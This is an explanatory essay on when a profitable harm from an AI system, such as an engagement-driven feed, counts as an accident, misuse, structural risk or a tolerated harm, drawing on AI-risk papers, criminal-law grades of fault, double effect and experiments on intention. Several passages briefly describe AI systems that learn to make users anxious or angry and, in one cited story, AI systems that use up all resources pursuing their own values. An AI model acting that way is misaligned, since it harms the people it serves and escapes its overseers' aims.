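# When a Profitable Harm from an AI System Is an Accident and When It Is a Choice

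## What accident, misuse and tolerated harm mean in writing on AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems rank social media posts, score loan applicants and match advertisements to people. Companies usually train such a system to raise a measurable number that tends to rise and fall with revenue. Sometimes the system raises that number in a way that hurts users or bystanders, and the company earns more as a result. Whether such a harm is an accident or a choice depends on what people at the company wanted, what they knew, and what they did once they knew. The distinction matters to courts, to people who keep databases of AI incidents and to anyone forecasting what AI labs will do. The terms used to draw it come largely from the literature on AI risk, where writers use them in different senses.

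A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A company runs a social media feed and sells advertising beside it. Its engineers train the model that ranks posts to increase the time people spend reading. Time spent is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company or its users want. People read for longer when posts make them angry or anxious, so the model learns to show more of those posts, and advertising income rises. Nobody at the company intended to upset users. Some months later, its analysts report the pattern and identify a change to the model that would fix most of the problem but lose some of the advertising income, and the managers decide to leave the model as it is.

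"Accident" seems the right word for the upset during the first months. After the report it fits badly, and "misuse" fits little better, since the managers would happily take the money without the upset.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains a much-cited definition of accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. It later describes them as cases where a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Unintended harm is usually also unexpected, so both words fit most accidents. Once the analysts report, the upset caused by the feed is still unintended, in the sense that nobody is aiming at it, but the managers can hardly call it unexpected.

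The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The designer rewarded the robot for cleaning and forgot about vases. Such a reward may "implicitly express indifference" to whatever it leaves out, and a system that maximises it will cause a large disruption for a tiny gain. The indifference is in the reward, since the designer cares about the vase and would correct the reward after learning of the damage. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the engineering went wrong: the designer wrote down the wrong objective, had the right one but found it impractical to check often enough, or trained the system on poor data. Their scheme has no category for a management decision to keep a harmful objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the paper's problem types to real deployments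 and looked for aspects of each that the technical categories fail to address.

All definitions of misuse involve a person doing something wrong with AI, but they differ on whether a company can misuse its own product. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, write of people using AI "in an unethical manner", with malicious motives as the clearest case. This is broad enough to include the feed's managers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define misuse more narrowly, as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) A company that builds and runs its own feed cannot commit misuse in this sense. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, include corporations among the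 possible misusers, but only when they deploy a system in order to cause harm, which the feed's managers do not aim to do.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the terms "accident" and "misuse" had a deeper fault. Both direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. With an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. They proposed a third perspective, which they called structural. The test is whether changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the risk. Deterring a criminal or training an engineer better can prevent a misuse or an accident, but a structural risk stays roughly the same because others face the same incentives.

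Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is harder to classify than they allow. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe rightly read this as a lesson about incentives, but it was also a decision by a few identifiable people to put others at risk for the sake of a project, and they could have left the brake on. A forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that structural risk overlaps with other categories. Some of the risks it lists also involve malice, and reserving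 the term for risks where structure matters most leaves the category with vague boundaries.

The market pressure on companies is real. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and firms that spend heavily on it may fall behind faster rivals. Suppose the company in the opening case fixed its feed and its users left for a competitor's angrier one. The total amount of upset would hardly fall, and it would be apt to call the harm structural. If the users would have stayed, the managers' decision is enough to explain the harm.

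By 2025 the vocabulary had grown. Shah and colleagues, now including Dafoe, divide the field into four areas: misuse; misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent; mistakes, in which the system causes harm the developer did not intend, without knowing that it will; and structural risks. The first three are defined by reference to the developer's intent. Once the managers have read the report and kept the model, the harm is no longer clearly against the developer's intent, and it need not be structural either. It therefore doesn't clearly fit any of the four areas, although it is the central case for a company trading its users' welfare against income. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive. They group risks by the defences needed and consider only harms grave enough to damage humanity as a whole.

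### Critch and Russell's decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives that case its own category. The paper's method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers use a series of questions to sort possible failures so that every failure has a category. The tree starts with a society-scale harm caused by AI and continues with questions about the people who created the system. Each answer either determines the type of harm or leads to the next question.

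| Question | Answer that settles it | Type | Critch and Russell's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | The 2010 "flash crash", in which many firms' trading programs interacted |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | Hate speech that a company generated to test its filters leaks onto the internet |
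| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant that makes its users distrust one another |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | No | 4. Willful indifference | A company whose automated testing creates problems that only its own tools solve |
| Are the creators mainly state actors? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization | AI for terrorism |
| The same question | Yes | 6. State weaponization | AI in war or law enforcement |

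The third question separates "worse than expected" from "willful indifference", and the stories illustrating these two types are similar enough to show how much the answer matters. In the first, a technology giant releases an email helper that suggests replies and privately explains to the user why each might be a good idea. The helper learns from how often people send its suggestions. They send more when the explanation makes them nervous, such as by pointing out how the other person might take offence, so the helper learns to make them worry. It takes years for everyone to notice, and the creators then wish they had asked users how they felt about their email.

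The second story concerns "X-corp", which uses an automated A/B testing system that tries out variants of its product on users and keeps whatever expands the user base. The system starts gaining users by leading existing ones to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that the company has no adequate check on whether the process benefits users, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. Outside auditors can't reach a conclusion because the testing system is too opaque, no regulation requires it to be intelligible, and X-corp continues as before.

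Both systems learn to profit from trouble among their users, but their creators had different expectations. X-corp is not a clear example of a company that expected harm, however. Its employees complained that nobody was checking, but that is not the same as telling managers that harm was occurring, and the audit proved nothing. Critch and Russell's illustration of "willful indifference" therefore covers a company that avoids finding out about harm as well as one that knows. Those are different states of mind, and outsiders need different evidence to show them.

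The tree also doesn't account for changes over time. If the makers of the email helper had noticed the distrust and kept the helper anyway, the harm would have moved from the third type to the fourth with no change to the software. Critch and Russell seem to have this kind of shift in mind when they remark that employees may detect a harm of the second or third type and still find change difficult if the company is "already profiting greatly". Competition also has a limited role in their scheme. The first question is whether the technology has a unified creator, so a single company that keeps a harmful feed because it fears its rivals moves on to the later questions and is classed as willfully indifferent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have focused on the rivalry.

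Grey and Segerie draw a similar distinction by treating accidents and "indifference" as two separate amplifiers of risk. They say indifference happens when companies knowingly accept risks to maintain market position or revenue, and that it typically begins innocently. Their example is tobacco companies, which meant to sell an enjoyable product, learned from internal research that it caused cancer, and kept marketing it.

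### Aligned with whom?

People also commonly call the feed misaligned. Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what it ought to pursue, so the description is incomplete without saying whose aims determine what the system ought to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two answers in *Aligned with Whom?*. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, their word for the entity that creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of society at large, including the interests of everyone it affects. The difference between the two consists of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who have not agreed to them. A feed can serve its operator perfectly and still make people miserable, in which case it is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

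In two of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark develops a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. In the first, he finds out that the system sharply increases political polarisation and does not change course. Korinek and Balwit count this as a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal it had. In the second, Mark is dismayed by the same discovery. They count this as a failure of direct alignment, because he specified too narrow a goal and got side effects he did not want. The software is the same in both examples, so the classification depends only on how Mark responds to the discovery.

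Neither example covers a Mark who is dismayed but keeps using the model, and that case is probably the most worrying. Korinek and Balwit give a hint of how to treat him when they describe goals and actions as two sides of one thing, so that an observer can infer people's goals from what they do. By that reasoning, a Mark who keeps the model has shown that he ranks engagement above ending the polarisation, and the system serves his goals as he ranks them. His dismay shows only that he would have preferred to end the polarisation without losing engagement. On this view, the feed in the opening case came into line with its operator's goals once the analysts reported, although its code had not changed.

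Social alignment poses its own difficulty because members of a society disagree about which outcomes are better. Korinek and Balwit respond that people still agree on how to rank some outcomes, and they call a system socially aligned if its choices respect that partial ranking. The standard is clear about saving lives and about active discrimination against minorities, but it may not settle how much anger in political news is too much.

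Many definitions of alignment don't specify whom an AI system should be aligned with. Korinek and Balwit note that Paul Christiano's definition refers to what the operator wants, while Stuart Russell's refers to objectives aligned with "our own" without specifying who "we" are. The meaning can also change within a single work. Grey and Segerie first describe misaligned systems as conflicting with human values "irrespective of developer intentions", then say that misalignment occurs despite good human intentions, and in their discussion of accidents describe it as AI knowingly acting against the developer's intent. After the managers' decision, the feed is misaligned under the first description but hardly under the other two.

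### The quarrel over "accident"

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to dividing existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss, into accidents and misuse. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without properly accounting for the harm to others, and regards this as the default for any unregulated technology with large potential externalities. Calling the resulting harm an accident absolves the people who built and deployed the system, though they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that they intended the harm, yet almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are merely somewhat selfish, and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. If Krueger is right, most of the danger falls between accident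 and misuse, and people who think only in those two categories will miss it. Krueger later narrowed the objection to the use of the words as a dichotomy.

Recent work still divides AI risk into two kinds. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) compare the danger of AI with the wrong goals to the danger of obedient AI used by people who would misuse it. They argue that many current techniques for reducing the first danger plausibly increase the second. This tradeoff is serious, but neither category covers a company that deploys AI knowing its side effects.

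Several people who replied to Krueger thought that calling a harm an accident doesn't clear anyone of blame. Rohin Shah, lead author of the later DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" did sound like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned a good deal of blame. John Wentworth said that the word "accident" usually brings to mind a "painfully obvious risk" that nobody mitigated.

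Work on safety supports their view of how "accident" is used. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that systems safety distinguishes undesired outcomes, which include losses, accidents and mishaps, from hazards, the conditions that can lead to them. The distinction does not depend on fault. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) examine Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and find common mechanisms in the organisations involved, which they argue AI developers share. However, some readers may still take "accident" to mean that nobody is to blame. Olivier Coutu, another commenter, said road-safety specialists are giving up the word for this reason, and Shah granted that it does convey blamelessness in situations that do not involve deploying a product. Writers who care whether readers assign blame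 therefore need to address blame separately.

Byrnes also argued on practical grounds that there has to be a word for disasters that the people who switched the system on did not want, because people new to the subject tend to assume, even after repeated correction, that somebody must have wanted an AI catastrophe. Another forum post, *Proposal*, recommended "accident risk" for this purpose. Evan Murphy suggested "recklessness" instead, and Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who hear of "recklessness risk" will not feel reckless and will conclude that they are not responsible.

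Krueger replied to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident." Bensinger proposed sorting outcomes by whether the developers intended them. Krueger asked whether "intend" means that they sought the outcome or merely that it was a known or predictable result of what they did, and most of the dispute depends on the answer. Under the first meaning, the upset in the opening case is never intended, while under the second it becomes intended when the managers read the report, if not before. Byrnes eventually agreed that accident versus misuse is a poor dichotomy for catastrophes from very advanced AI, and gave the example of two countries whose AI systems fight a war for them and wipe out humanity in the crossfire. Seb Farquhar had already placed negligent but unintended events between accident and misuse.

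Krueger's case is, if anything, stronger for ordinary profitable harms than for the extinction risks the post was about. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of that size, so developers can only estimate the probability of one, and they can sincerely disagree about it. But a company can measure every quarter whether its feed upsets people.

### Whose values an outcome shows

All these schemes classify a harm by the party who wanted it. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubted that there need be only one such party. Grace starts by defining each category by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, those in power did not want it, but it happened through error. Grace then gives the example of Bob, who is considering an AI system to plan strategy for his business. The system will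 make the difference between thriving and struggling. He suspects that if this sort of thing continues, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles while believing in climate change.

When the systems finally use all available resources to keep certain businesses nominally successful, they are satisfying their own values, which sounds like misalignment. But Bob chose this knowingly, which sounds like misuse, and legislators or the system's makers may have left the decision to Bob by accident. Grace concludes that the outcome required both Bob's choice and the AI's strange values.

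The story assumes an AI with wants of its own, whereas a ranking model has at most an objective, but the point about joint causes still applies. The feed does harm both because its objective is a poor proxy for users' welfare and because the managers know this and keep it anyway. "Misaligned" describes the system, while "accident" and "misuse" describe people's conduct, so finding that a system is misaligned does not settle whether the harm was an accident or misuse.

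### The words as used from here on

An *accident* is a harm that the people who built or run a system did not want and did not knowingly accept. Engineers use the word more broadly, for any undesired loss. A company that causes an accident through gross carelessness can still deserve all the condemnation that Boeing received.

*Misuse* is harm that someone using an AI system intends to cause. Harm that is only a side effect of making money is not misuse.

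A *tolerated harm* is one that nobody intends but that the deployer knows about and lets continue because removing it would cost money. The deployer is the company that uses the system and earns money from it. The nearest term in the literature is Critch and Russell's "willful indifference", though their example extends to companies that deliberately avoid learning about the harm.

*Structural risk* comes from incentives and competition among many actors rather than from one actor's error or malice. It can lead to a tolerated harm, as when a deployer keeps a harmful feed because it fears a rival, but keeping the feed is still the deployer's decision. Each use of *misalignment* in this report specifies whose aims the system fails to serve.

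In these terms, the upset in the opening case was an accident until the analysts reported it and has been a tolerated harm since. The case is easy to classify because the report was clear and the managers read it. When managers only suspect a harm, or have arranged not to ask about it, the law's grades of fault (purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence) allow finer distinctions.

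## When a foreseen side effect counts as chosen

Criminal law needs a scale of fault because many harms fall somewhere between malice and bad luck. The best-known American scale has four grades and is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that state legislatures can adopt as they see fit. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) says the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* lists the same four grades. Every example in the table concerns a company whose ranking model upsets its users.

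| Grade | Meaning in the Code, shortened | The ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | Managers tell engineers to build a model that makes users angry |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Analysts show managers that the model upsets users, and the managers keep it |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | Analysts warn that the model may well be upsetting users, and the managers carry on regardless |
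| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it is a gross departure from reasonable care | Nobody thinks to check, though any careful company would have |
| None (blameless accident) | | The company checks carefully, and the upset has a cause that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |

In the Code, "intentionally" means purposely, so managers who know that their model upsets people but merely tolerate it do not upset them intentionally. This helps the managers only when the offence specifically requires purpose. Knowledge is normally enough for an offence that a person must commit "wilfully", and if a statute does not specify a state of mind, purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough.

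Knowledge is a demanding standard for one person to meet but an easy one for a large company. Suppose the model gives each reader a one in 10,000 chance of serious distress and has ten million readers. The managers can't be certain that it will distress any particular reader, but they can be practically certain that it will distress somebody, and should expect about a thousand cases. The Code's definition doesn't specify whether the result is harm to a particular reader or harm across all readers. If it is harm across all readers, the makers of almost any mass product knowingly harm someone, so knowledge alone can't show that they did wrong. Recklessness and negligence both require an unjustifiable risk, but the definition of knowledge doesn't, so any justification has to come from elsewhere in the law.

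The standard for knowledge is also lower for existing facts than for future results. Being aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. This rule matters for managers who suspect a harm and avoid confirming it, a practice lawyers call willful blindness.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes an older, philosophical way of separating purpose from knowledge. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the usual illustration, a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Defenders of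 the doctrine condemn the terror bomber and may excuse the tactical bomber, even if both are equally certain to kill the same number of people.

Two feeds show the same contrast. The company behind the anger feed, from the opening case, earns more because users are upset. The company behind the photo feed earns more by promoting holiday photographs, which most people enjoy and linger over. The photographs leave some users feeling lonely, but those users read no longer than they otherwise would, so their loneliness doesn't add to the company's income. Managers at both companies have read an analyst's report on the upset and turned down a fix that would reduce income, so the upset is a tolerated harm in both cases.

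The doctrine treats a harm as a means rather than a side effect if it helps to produce the benefit, as the upset does in the anger feed. The feed's managers would gladly do without the upset if the money stayed the same, but that doesn't make it a side effect. Nearly everyone who uses a harmful means would prefer a harmless one that worked as well. Even a terror bomber might be glad if the enemy surrendered before anyone died.

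The photo feed's managers are not excused just because the loneliness earns them nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it a misreading of the doctrine to think that a harm is permissible just because the agent foresaw it without intending it. The good end must also be important enough to compensate for the harm, and the agent must try to keep the harm small. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to accept extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. If the managers rejected a workable fix because it would reduce their income, they refused to give up that benefit. They might still argue that the lost income would have been out of proportion to the loneliness, but the doctrine provides no measure for comparing the two. Critics complain that the proportionality condition is vague and that other moral principles end up deciding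 the cases.

Another difficulty is that some harms are so close to the agent's means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends them or only foresees them. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, traces it to Philippa Foot's paper on abortion and double effect. A man who kills an enemy he suspects of plotting against him could say that he intended only his own future security. The anger feed's managers could say that they need their users' attention and have no use for their distress. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and if people may describe their means as narrowly as they like, hardly anyone ever intends a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

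Warren Quinn distinguished direct agency, in which victims come to harm because the agent deliberately involves them in something that serves the agent's purpose, from indirect agency, in which the agent does not involve them in this way. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the harm itself is useful. On this view both feeds are probably cases of direct agency, because each company draws people into reading to earn money from it, and the reading upsets some of them. The harm to readers' families, who have to live with the bad moods, involves only indirect agency. Quinn thought that direct agency needs a larger offsetting benefit but is not always wrong. The photo feed is harder to justify on his version than on the traditional one.

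### The chairman experiment

Most people who judge these companies have never heard of double effect. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested how ordinary speakers describe a case much like the photo feed. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories at random. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the program helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about helping it either.

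Of those who read the first story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military version on 42 people, in which a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill knowingly moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire. This time, 77% called the harm intentional and 30% called the help intentional. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53).

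The finding has held up well. In a much larger replication, 7,982 participants answered on a seven-point scale, and the average rating for "intentionally" was 5.34 in the harm story and 2.17 in the help story. The effect was somewhat bigger than Knobe's. Researchers have also found the asymmetry in other languages and among young children.

They disagree about what the result means. *The Knobe Effect*, a short review, divides the explanations into those that appeal to the concept of intentional action and those that don't. If moral judgment is part of the concept, the respondents were using the word correctly, and a side effect can be intentional partly because it is bad. If it isn't, disapproval of the chairman may have distorted their answers. Adams and Steadman accepted the result as a fact about language but doubted that it showed much about the concept, and Knobe replied to them.

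*Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (Laurent, Reich and Skorinko, 2020) found that people were answering different questions. Readers of the harm story took the question to be whether the chairman intentionally acted, knowing that harm would follow. Readers of the help story took it to be whether he helped intentionally, or why he acted. On this account, the 82% were agreeing that the chairman acted knowingly, and it is possible that nobody made a mistake. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) instead proposes that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and that they think of costs as incurred intentionally, whereas a free benefit is not a cost. If either explanation is right, ordinary speakers use "intentionally" for what the Code would call knowledge.

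Newer work counts somewhat against the view that the asymmetry is a mistake. People are also more likely to say that someone *knew* about a side effect when it is bad. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect* (2026) challenges the idea that performance errors cause this difference, using three studies designed to reduce such errors. In one, participants saw the harm and help cases side by side, and in another, the researchers explained the effects to them. A meta-analysis by Maćkiewicz and co-authors found the effect on judgments about knowledge to be robust, though its size varied a lot.

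The asymmetry is a problem for anyone sorting cases, whichever side is right. A person who disapproves of a feed is likely to call its harm intentional and then cite the intention as a reason for disapproving. Legal training may not prevent this. *Not as Bad as Painted*, by Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues, describes a 2017 study by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, which suggested that even legal experts see more intention behind a side effect when it is very bad than when it is only somewhat bad. A test that doesn't depend on how bad the outcome was is therefore useful.

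### Two counterfactual tests

Such tests ask what the agent would have done if the facts about the outcome had been different. One can change the facts in two ways:

- *Guaranteed:* suppose the outcome were going to happen whichever option the agent took. Would the agent still prefer the original option?
- *Removed:* suppose neither option could produce the outcome. Would the agent still prefer the original option?

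A "no" suggests that the outcome was a reason for acting. The second question resembles a test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses. Under this test, people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base their definition on the first question. An agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming to him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire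 if the car were certain to burn anyway.

For the feeds, the two policies are keeping the current model and adopting the fixed one. The table gives hypothetical quarterly income in millions of dollars, with the current model first. A third, mixed feed gets four of its extra ten million from upsetting people and the other six from posts they enjoy.

| Feed | As things stand | Upset guaranteed under both models | Upset removed under both models |
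|---|---|---|---|
| Anger feed | 100 v. 90 | 100 v. 100 | 90 v. 90 |
| Photo feed | 100 v. 90 | 100 v. 90 | 100 v. 90 |
| Mixed feed | 100 v. 90 | 100 v. 94 | 96 v. 90 |

The anger feed's managers would have no reason to keep the current model under either supposition, so by both tests they intend the upset. This is true even if they regret it. If they disliked the upset as much as losing two million dollars, they would value the current model at 98 and the fixed one at 90. If the upset were guaranteed, they would value both at 98, so they would again have no reason to prefer the current one. The photo feed's managers would keep the current model under both suppositions, so they do not intend the loneliness.

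Many real feeds are probably mixed, and for those the tests give different answers. The mixed feed's managers would keep the current model even with the upset removed, because it would still earn six million more, so by Duff's standard they don't intend the upset. They would also keep it if the alternative were guaranteed to produce the same upset. But Ward and colleagues allow for people who act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Their example is Alice, who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax. Under their refined definition, people intend the outcomes in the smallest set that would make the alternative just as good if all of them were guaranteed. For the mixed feed, that set contains both the upset and the enjoyment, so the managers intend both. A company with a mixed feed can therefore truthfully say that it would have done the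 same thing without the upset, even though the upset was part of its reason.

Ward and colleagues express the definition with a diagram of causes. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from the agent's decision through the outcome to something the agent values. In the anger feed, the path runs from the choice of model to upset, then to reading time and income. In the photo feed, the path from the model ends at loneliness.

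The diagram must show the world as the agent believes it to be. Managers who don't know that their model upsets people can't intend the upset, however much they earn from it. Ward and colleagues also apply their definition to software, including a recommender that shows addictive content because this keeps its user watching. By that definition, the anger feed's ranking model might have "intended" to upset people during the months when its owners didn't know it was doing so. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the same definition to an algorithm's design, where the test is whether causing an outcome is the reason for the algorithm's structure. But a company's fault depends on the managers' diagram, and the analysts' report adds the missing arrow to it.

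This test is hard to apply in practice. Ward and colleagues tried a behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin, which the researchers took as evidence that it had intended to get the user medical attention. In another trial, the model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading would be that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise the text, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Changing the facts can also change what the agent believes or wants, and this problem is at least as hard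 to avoid when testing a company's managers.

### The same problem of closeness, in symbols

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already defined intention by a similar comparison. They noticed that whether an outcome counts as intended depends on which variables the causal model uses. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. The person who diverts the trolley counts as intending to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, but as intending his death if a single variable covers both.

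The anger feed's managers can use the same device by dividing "upset" into arousal, which keeps people reading, and distress, which does not, and then claiming to intend only the arousal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine one without the other. The company can partly investigate this by looking for posts that hold attention without causing distress. If it has looked and found none, the separate variables are hard to defend.

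Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also differs from Ward and colleagues' in that agents intend only the best of the results they think their action might have. Suppose that irritation earns the anger feed slightly more than despair, and that both earn more than calm. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the managers intend the irritation but not the despair. Ward and colleagues' definition can count both as intended, because the extra income depends on both. Ward and colleagues criticise the earlier definition for omitting outcomes that were plainly among the agent's reasons, and for sometimes including outcomes the agent could not influence.

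According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) proposes another logic so that definitions don't count every foreseen side effect as intended.

### Blame without intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame separately from intention. To find how blameworthy an action is for a harm, they compare it with each alternative:

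blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the action makes the harm than the alternative would, or zero if it does not make the harm more likely. N is a number larger than the cost of any option. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. If the alternative costs no more than the action, there is no reduction. The final figure is the highest that any alternative gives.

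Suppose that either feed has a 90% chance of causing widespread upset under its current model and a 10% chance under the fixed one, and that the fix costs ten million dollars. Then δ is 0.8. If N is 20 million, blameworthiness is 0.8 × 10/20, or 0.4. If N is 100 million, it is 0.72. The anger feed and the photo feed get the same result because the formula has no term for whether the harm was useful. The result depends heavily on whether lost profit should count as a cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce costs with the case of a man who could save another only by giving up his own life, and they let whoever builds the model partly decide which costs to include. Someone who thinks that losing ten million dollars doesn't excuse the harm would leave that cost out and get 0.8.

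The formula can use the probabilities an agent should have believed instead of the ones he did believe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, and they would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them. The formula can therefore cover managers who were negligent about a risk as well as those who knew about it.

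The measure gives strange results when competition is strong. If most users would move to a rival's equally upsetting feed, the fix might reduce the chance of widespread upset only from 90% to 80%, and δ would fall to 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each bears little blame for the collapse of the stock, but as a group they could have prevented it and are almost wholly to blame. This is the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, and it shows that a low score for one company doesn't mean nobody is at fault. If the harm was certain to happen anyway, even an agent who fully intended it scores zero.

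### Unintended but chosen

The photo feed's managers know about the loneliness and have turned down a fix. By the counterfactual tests they do not intend the loneliness, but under the Code they cause it knowingly. Most of the people Knobe surveyed would probably say that they caused it intentionally. Ward and colleagues say that their definition captures only direct intent, which requires the agent to desire the outcome, at least as a means. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. Hal Ashton, whose list of requirements for a legal definition Ward and colleagues use, gives the example of someone bombing a plane to collect insurance on it. The passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the payout, but few people would accept that as a defence to murder.

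The verdicts differ because intention depends on a person's reasons, while choice depends on their options. The managers had two models, knew that one would make some users lonely, and picked that one for the money. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone can save two people and ruin a new pair of shoes, save a third person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing, and decides to save the one. Compared with doing nothing, the decision shows only an intention to save a life. Compared with saving two, it also shows an intention to protect the shoes. Similarly, compared with having no feed, picking the photo feed shows only a wish to run a profitable business. Compared with picking the fixed model, it shows that the managers also intended to avoid the cost of the fix.

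By this standard everyone chooses some harms, but calling a harm chosen doesn't by itself condemn it. A city that allows cars chooses some road deaths, and a feed with a billion users will upset somebody whatever it shows. The city can defend its choice by pointing to what cars are worth to people and what it has done to make the roads safer. The managers can try to defend theirs by pointing to the cost of the fix and the amount of loneliness it would prevent, but they can't replace that defence by saying they didn't intend the harm.

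Intention still helps predict what a company will do next. The photo feed's managers would have no reason to refuse a better fix that removed the loneliness without reducing everyone else's enjoyment. No such fix exists for the anger feed, because the upset brings in the extra money, so its managers will always have a reason to resist any remedy that works.

Both judgments assume that the managers knew of a workable alternative. If the analysts had found the upset but no way to reduce it short of closing the feed, the managers would still have caused it knowingly. But their decision to stay in business would be much weaker evidence of how little they were willing to give up to spare their users.

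## The questions to ask of a case, in order

To decide whether managers chose a harm, an investigator has to find out what they knew, what else they could have done, and what they did. Five questions cover this:

1. What was the system set to optimise, and did it do so or malfunction?
2. Who knew of the harm, and when?
3. Was a fix available, and what would it have cost?
4. Who decided, and on what stated ground?
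5. What happened after the company had notice of the harm?

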